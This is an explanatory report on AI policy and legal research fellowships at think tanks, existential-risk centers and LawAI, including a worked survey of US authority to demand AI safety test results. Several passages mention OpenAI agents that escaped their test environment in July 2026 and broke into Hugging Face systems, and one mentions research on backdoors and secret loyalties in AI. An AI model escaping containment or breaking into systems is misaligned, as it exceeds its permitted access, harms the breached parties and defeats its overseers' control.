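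Horizon could measure the gain fairly easily, because it already grades a work test during selection. It could set a similar test after the ten weeks and have graders mark both without knowing which came first. But Horizon selects people partly because they did well on the first test, and some of them were lucky that day, so their average would probably fall on a second test if they had learned nothing. The measured gain could therefore be smaller than the real one. Horizon could correct for this by giving a random half of the cohort the second test before the training starts and the other half the same test afterwards.

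## Research fellowships at think tanks and governance institutes

A research fellow spends most of the fellowship on one supervised project. At GovAI and IAPS, the fellowship lasts about twelve weeks, and the first two are mostly orientation. RAND, a large nonprofit research organization in the US, has offered longer fellowships on AI and security.

### Choosing a question and agreeing its scope

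Research fellows at GovAI choose their own subject. Their supervisors comment on the proposal, and research managers help them decide which project and kind of output would be most valuable. Fellows at IAPS have less choice, since most join a supervisor's existing work, but a research fellow still spends the first weeks agreeing on the exact question with the supervisor. After that, the fellow is primarily responsible for the analysis and writing.

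The most common mistake at this stage is probably picking a question that is too broad. For example, a fellow might want to know how countries could enforce a treaty on advanced AI, but nobody could cover the law, diplomacy, intelligence and chip design involved well in ten weeks. A supervisor might suggest looking only at detection, and then at a single method, such as whether one country could spot another's undeclared training run from a data center's electricity use. The fellow can then list what the project needs, such as power figures for known data centers and a few engineers to interview, and has a better chance of discovering in week three, rather than week nine, if the figures are secret.

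According to IAPS, Christian Chung and Romeo Dean, two fellows in its 2024 cohort, studied how detection mechanisms for AI treaties might affect geopolitics, and Dean looked at how far world powers can monitor each other's progress in AI.

A narrow question may still be one that no policymaker has asked. A fellow could spend ten weeks designing a license for AI models when no agency has the power to issue one and no legislator plans to create it. Such work is sometimes useful years later, but it does little to help a fellow who needs a job in the spring. GovAI fellows choose their own subject, which makes this problem more likely. At IAPS, the supervisor was usually working on the subject before the fellow arrived and may well know who wants the results. But IAPS fellows get less practice choosing a question, a skill they will need if they ever run their own research.

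Malou van Draanen Glismann, a Stanford student, had to find both a research question and people to work on it during a summer fellowship at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. In Stanford FSI's *On Governing Frontier AI Models*, she counts setting up her own paper and recruiting collaborators among her most significant accomplishments, and says it taught her the importance of stating research questions clearly. She also interviewed a Taiwanese official about Taiwan's planned AI law for her comparative research on AI benchmarks, which suggests that even a summer fellow can get time with a senior official if the request is specific enough.

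### Supervision and feedback

Fellows at both institutes meet their supervisors every week. IAPS fellows also have a weekly coaching session with a fellowship coordinator on project management, productivity and career plans, which leaves more of the supervisor's time for research.

Time for supervision and coaching is scarce. With 45 fellows, IAPS would have to arrange 45 supervision meetings and 45 coaching sessions a week. If each lasted an hour, they would take 90 hours of other people's time, not counting time spent reading drafts. IAPS therefore relies partly on outside mentors. Of the four mentors it features from its 2026 cohort, two work elsewhere: Mauricio Baker at RAND and Oxford, and Caroline Jeanmaire at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Outside mentors also bring contacts that IAPS may lack, but they have their own employers and deadlines.

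A fellow who meets with a supervisor for an hour a week gets about 12 hours of supervision in 480 hours of work. If the supervisor misses two meetings in a row, the fellow works for three weeks without correction, almost a third of the time left after orientation. Sending a page of text and two or three specific questions before each meeting helps, because a supervisor who has to ask what happened that week will have little time left to discuss the fellow's argument.

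Fellows can get feedback from more readers at work-in-progress sessions. At GovAI, fellows use them to comment on each other's work, while at IAPS they are one way to get comments from researchers and policy staff. The sessions are good for finding unclear writing. A lawyer can tell an engineer that a paragraph makes no sense, but may not notice that an estimate of chip production is ten times too high. Fellows may also put off presenting until their draft looks respectable, when they have little chance to change its structure.

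### Review, publication and the final presentation

GovAI and IAPS promise plenty of feedback in their calls for applicants but do not describe a formal outside review before publication. The supervisor may therefore be the main reviewer, which is a weakness because someone who helped shape an argument is badly placed to find its flaws. An outside expert could find them more easily but might need two weeks to reply, so a fellow who wants such a review should probably finish a full draft by week eight, only six weeks after orientation ends.

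Publication can take much longer than the fellowship. Severin Field, a 2026 IAPS fellow, contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI that IAPS still describes as forthcoming, but he has already published a blog post on what AI researchers think about self-improving AI. Journal articles take even longer than reports because of peer review. A fellow who will soon be applying for jobs may benefit more from publishing a good blog post now than from a report that comes out next year.

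A private briefing is quicker and can reach an official just before a decision. The fellow can also be franker about which options will fail. But the fellow may have nothing to show an employer, and outsiders cannot check the analysis or find out whether it had any effect.

IAPS fellows present their projects in the final week. The presentation gives them a firm deadline and practice explaining their work aloud, but it comes too late for the audience's criticism to change much. Three months may be too short for many of these projects, which would help explain why so many IAPS fellows extend their stay.

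### GovAI in London and Washington

GovAI's Washington fellows do the same kind of project as its London research fellows, but with more attention to how the US political system makes AI policy. GovAI had a Washington cohort in the fall of 2025, according to its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, and another of 16 people in the summer of 2026. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that some summer fellows took on new subjects and others extended earlier work. Extending earlier work is safer in a project this short because the fellow already knows the sources.

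Calvin Duff's fellowship project built on what he already knew. He had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese. As a GovAI winter fellow, he studied how people in Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to IAPS, which he joined later. Few other applicants could have done that project in three months. Hamish Low, who had covered technology and telecoms as a research analyst, used a GovAI summer fellowship to study the UK's AI sovereignty and its strategy for computing power, according to IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*.

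GovAI sometimes offers part-time places in Washington, with a proportionate salary, that suit people such as think tank researchers and government staffers, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. A staffer could choose a question that their own office has to answer, and would then have little trouble finding a reader. But the office would need to be comfortable with an outside organization paying its employee to work on the same subject.

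London also has an applied track for people who want to work in communications, operations, events, fundraising or similar fields. It is fairly new, and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* described fellows only as doing independent research. When GovAI first advertised the applied track for summer 2026, it planned for fellows to spend two weeks choosing their own projects and ten weeks working on them. Applicants had to explain how their project would prepare them for a non-research career. Earlier fellows had managed projects, organized an event and written a communications strategy for a new AI safety organization.

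GovAI then changed this arrangement. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, fellows work on projects that GovAI or a partner organization has pitched. According to the same call, the partners that had already submitted projects for summer 2026 included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks.

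GovAI does not say why it made the change, but there is a good case for it. An organization that asked for a communications plan will probably read it, and its staff may be able to judge its quality. The fellow also gets to know someone outside GovAI who can give a reference. However, a partner may be tempted to submit whatever work its own staff do not want to do. The more recent examples of applied work include building internal products and automating an organization's workflows. These tasks may be good training for operations, but they would not teach much about policy to a fellow who hopes to advise ministers.

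Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships* includes the call for summer 2027, which lists Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, two organizations that give or advise on grants, among past partners. The call directs applicants who want to communicate research to policymakers to the research track, because GovAI's researchers do their own policy engagement. A research fellow in London should therefore expect to both write up their findings and explain them to officials.

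### IAPS and its partners

IAPS selects fellows before matching them with projects. It asks for their preferences, then looks for a suitable mentor among its own researchers and its wider network. A fellow may sometimes switch between the research and applied tracks after receiving an offer if a project suits them unusually well.

The spring 2027 program runs from February 22 to May 14 and opens with two weeks in Washington. There, fellows meet their supervisors, train on AI systems and policy problems, work on their project plans with others, and attend roundtables and policy briefings. Fellows can start late in exceptional cases, but they miss some or all of the Washington program. They would have to make their first contacts by video call, which is a loss in a field where knowing people matters so much.

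After the opening, fellows in Washington can attend regular events and meet visiting experts at the office. London fellows also get an office, but IAPS warns them that it will have fewer activities. All fellows receive health benefits and $500 for professional development, and IAPS sometimes gives extra money to help with a career change.

The applied track suits people whose main asset is experience. Yvette Bourcicot, the former senior US Army official, worked with The Future Society on putting state AI safety laws into practice. She also helped bring senior people together to develop tools and policy for AI verification, or checking that someone is using AI or its hardware as they have promised. A recent graduate could have written a paper on either subject but would have found it much harder to bring those people together.

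IAPS placed fellows with partners well before the current version of this track. Three of its twelve fellows in 2024 worked on projects at The Future Society. One of them, Tereza Zoumpalova, led a public consultation of civil society groups before the AI summit in Paris. Her work had a fixed deadline and an obvious use, which independent research projects can easily lack.

### RAND's longer fellowships

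RAND's fellowship has changed its name, and it is unclear whether RAND still takes new fellows. The program used to belong to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND has since built on the work of that center and the Meselson Center to create the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST).

*Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a listing on an effective altruism website, gives the most recent terms. Fellowships typically last six months, are renewable up to three years, and can be full-time or part-time. Fellows may work remotely or from offices in the US or UK. Those in the US receive $40,000 to $200,000, plus health and dental support. The range is wide partly because the program accepts everyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. Applicants must be able to obtain a government security clearance, which excludes many of the international fellows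 whom IAPS could employ remotely.

These terms may be inaccurate, because an AI system wrote the listing and the website's operators ask readers to report inconsistencies. CAST's own page mentions staff jobs and opportunities for students at the RAND School of Public Policy, but no fellowship. RAND may have closed the program or may advertise it elsewhere.

RAND also hires "residents" on fixed-term contracts. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) offers $110,900 to $183,300 a year to contribute to and lead research on AI and security. A resident is closer to an ordinary employee than to a fellow, since RAND hires residents mainly for the work they do. For an experienced researcher, a residency may now be the more realistic way into CAST.

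A six-month fellowship at CAST is twice as long as one at GovAI or IAPS. The fellow's research has to fall within CAST's focus areas, which include computing power, the security of AI systems, energy, and risks involving both AI and biology. CAST is developing AI analysts to carry out its research "at machine speed and scale". If they work, they may take over some of the literature searches and first drafts that junior fellows have traditionally done to learn the job.

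RAND does some research for clients, such as government departments, that pay for a particular study. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among its funders. CAST's researchers, however, initiate much of their own work and depend on donors to fund it. A fellow could therefore work on a client's question, which guarantees a reader, or have more freedom on their own project but no guarantee that anyone in government wants the answer.

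Each fellow in RAND's Stanton fellowship on nuclear security does a year of independent research and may spend up to one day a week on research for clients, according to UBC's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program*. RAND then considers the written product for publication. RAND may have arranged its AI fellowship differently, since that program was open to undergraduates, while two recent Stanton fellows in RAND's *Stanton Fellows* have doctorates.

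RAND only considers Stanton fellows' studies for publication, so a fellow can finish one and still not get it published under RAND's name. That is a risk for a fellow whose next employer will want to see published work, although a paper RAND has agreed to publish probably carries more weight with officials than one a fellow has posted alone.

### What fellows work on

IAPS described the projects of all twelve fellows in its 2024 cohort. The table counts each fellow once, by main theme. Chung also worked on securing the AI systems that the federal government buys, but he appears under international cooperation because of his joint project with Dean.

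| Main theme | Fellows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| International agreements and cooperation | 5 | Monitoring other countries' AI progress, confidence-building measures between states, the network of AI safety institutes |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 | Assessing and reducing risks, monitoring models after release |
| Audits and safeguards | 2 | A way to audit AI use, a classification of safeguards for AI agents |
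| US federal policy | 1 | Recommendations on draft guidance, a bill and the work of a federal advisory board |
| Cyber defense | 1 | Agreements to give defense agencies early access to AI models |
| Chips | 1 | The value of on-chip mechanisms to US chip firms |

Seven of the twelve fellows in this IAPS cohort worked mainly on international or European policy, a high share for a think tank that now emphasizes Washington so heavily. None worked mainly on bias, jobs or privacy. Critics who say the field neglects current harms could fairly cite this cohort, though it was small and IAPS does not claim to cover all of AI policy.

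For later years, IAPS has published profiles that cover its fellows' backgrounds and interests rather than their projects, so they give only a rough idea of what the fellows went on to do. The 2025 list has 27 people, although IAPS reported 29 fellows that year. Seven of the 27 mention work on chips or computing power, compared with four of the 28 in 2026, but the difference could easily be due to chance. At least eleven of the 2026 fellows mention work on defense or on national or international security, which fits the institute's current focus.

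A fellow's project can differ from what their profile suggests. Dave Banerjee's profile in the 2025 list is mostly about computing power and technical research, but at IAPS he wrote a report on AI integrity, which involves keeping AI systems free of tampering, hidden backdoors and secret loyalties.

### Following one paper towards policymakers

Tao Burga joined the 2024 IAPS cohort soon after finishing his first degree at Brown University, where he studied the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. During the fellowship, he co-wrote a paper with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It explored the potential value of on-chip mechanisms to US chip firms. These features are built into a chip and could, for example, help confirm which country it is in.

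This was a sensible question for a policy paper. A government that wants to keep advanced chips out of certain countries could require such features, but firms that expected to lose money would lobby against the rule. The rule would have a better chance if the features also helped the firms, perhaps by making export permission easier to get. The likely readers were therefore export control officials and congressional staff who might draft a bill.

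IAPS describes the paper's question, Burga's part in it and CNAS's involvement, but doesn't give the paper's finding or name any official who used it. Burga went on to plan another project with CNAS, which suggests that the think tank valued his work but doesn't show whether that work affected government. IAPS tells applicants that past fellows have contributed to "projects with real impact", but it offers no evidence that this paper had any.

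Other fellows in the cohort had a more direct route to decision-makers because they had specific changes to suggest to texts that public bodies were writing. Christopher Covino developed recommendations on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Amin Oueslati led The Future Society's contribution to two of the groups working on the EU's code of practice.

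Influence would still be hard to prove. Someone would have to find a suggestion that was missing from one draft and present in the next, then check whether other organizations had also made it. With a text as widely discussed as the EU code, several probably had. The best evidence would be a drafter's explanation of why they changed the passage. Fellowship programs could ask for such explanations more often than they seem to.

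Fellows in the *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), another Washington think tank, work mainly on getting a policy idea adopted. Each fellow takes an idea on the safety of the most advanced AI and tries to move it towards implementation by talking to decision-makers and building coalitions. The fellowship is part-time, runs from September 30, 2026 to February 28, 2027, and has a $5,000 stipend. Success should be easier to observe than with a research paper, because an agency or legislature either takes up the idea or does not. But five months of part-time work is very little time to change a policy, and a fellow who has to promote an idea has less reason to look for evidence against it.

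## Summer fellowships at existential-risk centers

Several research fellowships began in university groups concerned with existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They usually took students for a summer, gave each a mentor and a stipend, and covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. In an early example, Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, launched in May 2020, planned to offer undergraduates $7,500 each for summer projects, with Open Philanthropy paying for 10 to 20 of them, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). By 2022, groups in Cambridge, Switzerland and Chicago had their own programs, and Open Philanthropy has funded all four.

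### ERA in Cambridge

Nandini Shiralkar founded the Cambridge program during the pandemic, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship*. It belonged to the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative until December 2022, when Shiralkar wrote in *Announcing ERA* that a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), would take it over. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* records a grant of £661,720 in January 2023. If the money covered only the 31 fellows in summer 2023, it came to about £21,000 each, including staff and event costs.

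The 2023 fellows worked on AI, biosecurity, climate change, nuclear weapons and miscellaneous other topics. By 2025, ERA was recruiting only for work on AI. The fellowship now also runs outside the summer. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the next round runs for ten weeks, up from eight in 2025, from January 18 to March 26, 2027, and pays £10,000 plus travel and weekday meals. The best fellows can then get funded full-time posts of six months or more to continue their research. ERA expects to take 30 to 35 people, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

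Fellows join one of three streams. Technical safety covers how AI systems behave and how to control them. Governance covers laws, institutions and company rules. Technical governance covers the measurements and checks that a rule would depend on, such as a way to verify how much computing power a developer has used. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists seven people in technical safety, eight in technical governance and nine in governance.

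The boundaries between streams are loose. The technical governance stream included Mia Baker, who worked on UK labor policy, and Prakriti Bandhan, a lawyer who studied when a risk is acceptable under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. With those two, the governance stream would have 11 of the 24 fellows.

### Mentors and research managers

An ERA fellow has two advisers, a mentor and a research manager. The mentor is an outside expert who advises on the subject in a weekly one-hour call. The research manager works for ERA, keeps the project on schedule and introduces the fellow to other researchers. Fellows can suggest mentors, but the research manager makes the final match after ERA has accepted the fellow.

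ERA estimated that its managers spent 1.5 to 4.5 hours a week on each fellow in 2023. This included a one-hour meeting, half an hour of preparation, and up to three hours commenting on drafts, discussing ideas, messaging and chatting around the office. ERA's staff page now lists seven research managers. With 35 fellows, each would look after five, which would take roughly one to three days a week.

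Most fellows rated the managers highly, especially for being available and giving quick feedback. Some complained that the managers were too junior, and one felt their manager was not very invested in the project, apparently because their worldviews differed. A junior manager can easily tell when a fellow has stopped making progress, but may not notice that the method is wrong. The mentor then has only an hour a week in which to spot the mistake. ERA says its current managers are active researchers, which should help.

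### What happened to the other programs

The University of Chicago's program is the most similar to ERA's. It started as the Chicago School of Existential Risk, a 12-week fellowship on AI and biosecurity listed on the website of the university's effective altruism group. The university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) now runs it in person for ten weeks. Each fellow gets an expert mentor and individual support from staff, according to XLab's *Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2024 Summer Research Fellowship*. In 2025, fellows could choose either $7,500 with free housing and meals or $9,500 without them, according to the university.

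XLab has also narrowed its subjects, though less than ERA. In 2024 it accepted projects on AI, dangerous pathogens, nuclear weapons and pressures such as climate-induced migration. *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)* mentions only AI safety, nuclear security and the overlap between them.

Stanford kept its range of subjects but restricted who could apply. In 2022 it had 33 fellows, 21 of them remote, and had advertised at effective altruism conferences and on the movement's forum. By 2025 it was taking only its own students (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, *SERI Summer Fellowship*). The 2026 fellowship paid $8,000 for ten weeks of full-time work on campus. The initiative gives no reason for the restriction in its 2026 call. One possible reason is that remote fellows had got less out of the program. In a survey of the 2022 fellows at Stanford, Cambridge and the Swiss program, remote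 fellows had roughly four people they felt comfortable asking for career help, compared with roughly ten for fellows who had spent at least some time together. But Stanford could have solved that problem by bringing outsiders to campus.

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) held its 2023 fellowship in Geneva and particularly wanted governance projects because it had close connections with policy organizations. A year later it became Pivotal Research and moved the fellowship to London. Asked why, the organizers said that few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. They had also learned that a fellowship is a poor way to build a new center for such work, because it lasts only a season and few people stay afterwards. Access to mentors was not a major concern, since most would talk to fellows by video anyway.

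The questioner pointed out that London already had similar programs while mainland Europe had few. The organizers largely agreed but still preferred London, where fellows would share an office with other organizations in the field. That choice makes sense for fellows who want a job at one of those organizations, but those who hoped to work with the UN bodies in Geneva may have been worse off.

### How they differ from think tanks

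People often expect a university program to have younger fellows, a wider choice of topics and less contact with policymakers than a think tank, and to have academic supervisors. Stanford's program fits this description fairly well. Its fellows are all students, their mentors are professors, postdoctoral researchers or industry experts, and the summer ends with a poster and a presentation. ERA, which is close to the University of Cambridge but separate from it, fits the description only in part.

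ERA takes undergraduates, but in the summer of 2026 they were all in the two technical streams. The governance stream included Yolanda Jinxin Ma, who had over 15 years of experience in universities, journalism and international bodies, and Anastasia Gnatenko, who had spent a decade at Google. ERA's mentors come from the university, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, GovAI and the large AI companies. A fellow may well get the same kind of supervisor as at a think tank.

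Fellows at both ERA and GovAI propose their own projects. Practice also varies between universities. In the 2022 survey, most Cambridge fellows said that more than half of their project idea was their own, while almost every Stanford fellow said less than half was. Think tanks differ more clearly in needing projects that fit their research program. ERA's managers wrote that they gave little thought to how a project fitted into a wider agenda, as long as it could help reduce existential risk.

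Three governance projects show what this freedom allows. Charles Alaimo, who graduated from Brown in 2025 and then taught English in Taiwan, looked for historical precedents for a Chinese program to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The question suits a university-style fellowship because no official needs the answer by a particular date, and a think tank with clients might have put it off.

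Gnatenko designed a system for reporting AI incidents in UK public services. This could just as easily have been a think tank project, and its quality would depend on talking to the people who would have to file the reports. Shefali Agrawal's 2025 project, listed in ERA's *Our Fellows*, was about how the US government could quickly bring in more AI security experts. Its main readers would be government agencies. A fellow in Cambridge can interview officials in Washington by video, but is less likely to hear informally that a similar proposal failed two years ago.

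ERA has tried to make up for the distance by holding an AI policy event at the House of Lords, a networking event with RAND and a two-day conference on technical governance in London. In 2023, it planned to give more time to networking towards the end of the fellowship but largely failed to, because fellows wanted to finish their research and many people were away for the August holidays, which a winter fellowship avoids.

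### Surveys, publications and careers

The joint 2022 survey is the most informative evaluation of these programs. Of the 78 fellows at Cambridge, Stanford and the Swiss program, 68 answered at least one of three questionnaires and 50 answered the last. The organizers could match only 25 of those 50 to answers from the start of the summer, so the before-and-after comparisons cover about a third of the fellows.

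The fellows enjoyed the program and valued the contacts they made above everything else. They rated their gain in research skill at 5.7 on average, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. Yet on average they felt no more comfortable taking on a long research project at the end than at the beginning, because most had gained a little confidence while a few had lost a lot. Some of those few may have discovered how hard research is, which is useful to know before starting a doctorate.

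ERA surveyed its 2023 fellows separately. They gave average ratings of 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they had gained, 7.1 for research skills and 7.7 for the events. ERA says that a majority responded but doesn't give the number, and it acknowledges that dissatisfied fellows may have been less likely to answer. Many respondents asked for more training in the methods their projects needed, which is hard to provide when projects range from studying treaties to writing proofs.

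ERA highlights publications including a paper on who should get access to AI models and another on verifying international AI agreements, but it does not say what share of fellows publish. Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, wrote a report on a possible UN role in AI governance with collaborators from the UN University and the Simon Institute, a think tank. Her co-authors gave the work a connection to the UN that she could hardly have built alone in eight weeks.

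The figures on careers are weaker. In 2023 ERA guessed, from personal contacts and "rough googling", that about 80% of its earlier fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk and 60% were doing research on it. Most of those alumni were still studying. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* now reports more than 200 people supported through its programs and names 27 with their employers, four of them at government AI institutes in the UK and the US. ERA chose the 27, so they are little evidence of what the rest are doing. At least one entry is also out of date, since it places Dennis at GovAI while her profile on the same page gives her current employer as Microsoft.

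### Should a first fellowship start from existential risk?

Governments often write good safety rules only after a disaster, but they would have no chance to do so after human extinction. If research can lower the risk even slightly, it may be worth a great deal, and a summer fellowship lets students find out whether they are good at it without a long commitment. In its call for 2027, ERA argues that the next two or three years could be critical for reducing the risks from advanced AI and that very few mentors and organizations are working on them. As evidence that the danger is real, it cites the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a good reason to train people in AI security, even for readers who don't believe that AI threatens human survival.

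A first fellowship can also settle a newcomer's priorities too early. A student interested in both extinction risks and biased welfare algorithms might spend ten weeks at an existential-risk program and leave with a mentor, a paper and thirty friends in that field, but none in the other. Her next job would then be much easier to get in existential risk, even though nobody had argued her out of her interest in welfare algorithms. ERA's stated aims give this worry some support, because it wants more people to take up existential-risk research and stay in it, and it counts putting fellows off the field as a failure.

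ERA replies that it teaches people to think for themselves. It told its 2023 fellows that it had no official view on most questions about existential risk and that they did not have to agree with the speakers or take any position on effective altruism. Some speakers were critical of the movement. ERA also expected only some fellows to stay in the field, and one of the six alumni whose stories it published that year was unsure whether he would.

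ERA's reply is a better answer to the charge of pressure than to the charge of narrowness. Fellows could disagree about how to reduce existential risk, but every project had to aim at reducing it. ERA also replied at a time when a fellow working on AI might have lunch with someone working on climate change or nuclear weapons. Now that every project is about AI, fellows have fewer chances to hear someone argue that another risk matters more.

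The 2022 survey suggests that most fellows at Cambridge and Stanford had decided to work on existential risk before they arrived. Across the three programs, fellows estimated about an 80% chance that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to existential risk, and that estimate did not rise over the summer. Their views of the risks shifted somewhat. AI was already the top concern at the start, and climate change fell in the rankings by the end.

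Newcomers' views and career plans changed more. The Swiss program had deliberately accepted some people who knew little about the subject, and its fellows started out less committed. Four became much less likely to pursue such a career, while another showed the largest increase in the survey. In Chicago, about two-thirds of the 2022 fellows were new to existential risk or effective altruism. The organizer reported that those new to existential risk came to see the work as dramatically more important, but gave no figures.

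The worry about early priorities is therefore strongest for the programs that do most to bring in new people. An organizer would count the change in Chicago as a success, but a critic could cite it as proof of steering. To find out which it was, a program could ask its fellows a year or two later which problems they think are most important and why, and ask the same questions of applicants it had narrowly rejected. Fellows who had merely absorbed the views around them would probably find it harder to explain what would change their minds.

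## Legal research fellowships

Lawyers who want to work on AI have their own fellowships, partly because they ask different questions from policy analysts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a policy analyst might have asked whether developers should have to report such incidents, while a lawyer would ask whether the law already requires it. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the answer under EU law depends largely on the definition of a "serious incident", which developers of the most advanced models must report. The definition includes "serious harm to property", but property here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but guidelines do not bind the courts. The lawyer would therefore also have to argue from the rule's purpose, which is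 to keep regulators informed about dangerous models.

Law graduates often start with a clerkship, a year or so of assisting a judge, and then move between law firms, government agencies and universities. Alexandra Jumper clerked for two federal judges, practiced at a firm and advised the State Department before joining the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where she had also been a summer fellow, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A ten-week summer fellowship fits this path well because law students usually have their summers free, but it competes with summer jobs at large firms, which usually pay more and often lead to a job offer.

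### The Institute for Law & AI

LawAI, formerly the Legal Priorities Project, is a think tank based mainly in Washington and Cambridge, England. It offers fellowships in US law, EU law and "Legal Frontiers", a track for new legal ideas such as designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions.

Applicants for the US and EU tracks need some formal legal training but no background in AI, according to LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*. Even someone about to start law school can apply for the US track. Legal Frontiers also considers economists, historians and computer scientists, but those who want to do technical research must find their own technical supervisor, which could be hard for someone new to the field.

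The US fellowship runs from June 14 to August 20, 2027, and pays $2,000 a week, according to LawAI. Fellows who move to Washington get another $10,000, for a total of $30,000 before tax. That is more than GovAI's Washington fellows get for three months. LawAI's EU fellows receive £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 if they move to Cambridge.

According to LawAI, its 2025 US fellowship was remote and lasted at least eight weeks, and students could finish it part-time during the semester. LawAI now wants US fellows in Washington and considers location when selecting law students. Fellows will meet more officials there, but the fellowship has become harder to combine with a family or a job elsewhere. LawAI describes its first winter fellowship, from January to April 2026, as mainly remote.

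LawAI's selection process is quicker than GovAI's or IAPS's. Applicants spend about 20 minutes on a form and 20 on a recorded interview, and those who advance have a 45-minute interview about their project. The listed steps don't include a work test. Unless the form asks for a writing sample, LawAI has little direct evidence of how well applicants write, a very important skill in legal research.

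LawAI reports 6,089 applications for its seasonal fellowships in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. It says the summer fellowship alone received 4,971, 6.8 times as many as the year before. That would mean about 730 summer applications in 2024, more than the 638 reported for all seasonal fellowships that year, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or use a different definition. The report doesn't include the number of places.

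Fellows usually agree on a topic with a mentor and can usually choose between a law review article and a policy brief, though some instead do research for several staff projects. Henry Thompson, an economist on the Legal Frontiers track, built a simple model of AI agents whose goals differ from humans' goals. He argued that budgets and government sanctions could still make such agents behave normally. Kevin Frazier put together an open-source syllabus on law and AI, according to LawAI's *Kevin Frazier*.

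### One legal question in outline

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published in July 2024, is a survey of US law that covers, among other questions, whether the Department of Commerce can make an AI company hand over its safety test results. Its lead author, Charlie Bullock, is on LawAI's permanent staff, but a fellow would go through much the same steps to research a question like this.

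An agency needs a legal basis for such a demand, so the fellow starts by looking for a statute. The best candidate is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president influence industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to enforce or administer the Act. An executive order delegates this power to the Commerce Department.

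President Biden relied on the Act in 2023, when Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to require developers of powerful models to report on training, security and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order did not name the section of the Act it relied on, so Bullock and his colleagues inferred it from the order's wording and Commerce's later statements. President Trump has since revoked the order, but that did not change the Act.

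The fellow also has to check that the Act is still in force. As of 2024, it was due to expire in September 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). That threat doesn't prove he had the legal authority, so the fellow would look up any extension and check whether Congress had changed section 705.

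The next step is to find the limits of the power. The information has to serve the purposes of the Act, although Congress has repeatedly broadened the Act's definition of "national defense". Commerce has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defense, and it last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Biden's order was unusual because it required reports indefinitely. Section 705 also only lets Commerce collect information, so Commerce could not use it to stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests.

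A company that sued would probably argue that Congress never intended the Act for this purpose. At a congressional hearing, one House member complained that Biden's order regulated AI without authorization. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, pointed out that the order also responded to concerns such as discrimination and job losses, which are hard to describe as national defense. Other critics argued that the Act covers production rather than restriction, or that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and his colleagues found those two arguments legally dubious but took the history of section 705 more seriously. They did not estimate a lawsuit's chance of success because it would depend too much on how Commerce used the power.

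The safest remedy is for Congress to give Commerce the power explicitly. A fellow might draft a clause like this:

> (a) The Secretary of Commerce may order a covered developer to provide the results of any test of a model's ability to cause serious harm, whether or not the developer has released the model.
>
> (b) The order must state its purpose, specify the results required and give the developer at least 14 days to provide them.
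>
> (c) The Secretary must protect trade secrets but may share results with other federal agencies that give them the same protection.
>
> (d) A developer may ask a federal court to set aside an order that exceeds this section.

Paragraph (a) removes the need to connect every request with national defense. It includes unreleased models because OpenAI said the main model in the Hugging Face attack was not intended for the public. Paragraph (b) makes it harder for Commerce to demand everything a company has. The EU AI Act places similar conditions on the European Commission's power to request information, which is summarized in the Commission's *Article 91*. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce that power since August 2, 2026.

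The draft still needs a penalty and a definition of "covered developer", which is hard to write because a law can easily miss important models. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its internal model passed that threshold. LawAI wants California to require them for all models of any company that develops frontier AI, since more efficient training will make smaller models more capable.

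A legal memo differs from a policy memo mainly in how readers can use it. A senator reads a policy memo to decide how to vote, while a lawyer at the Commerce Department needs a legal memo to judge whether an order would survive in court. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, used some of the same statutes to make recommendations to the White House, which is closer to a policy memo. A legal memo can be useful without recommending anything, and the researcher often has to report that the answer is uncertain.

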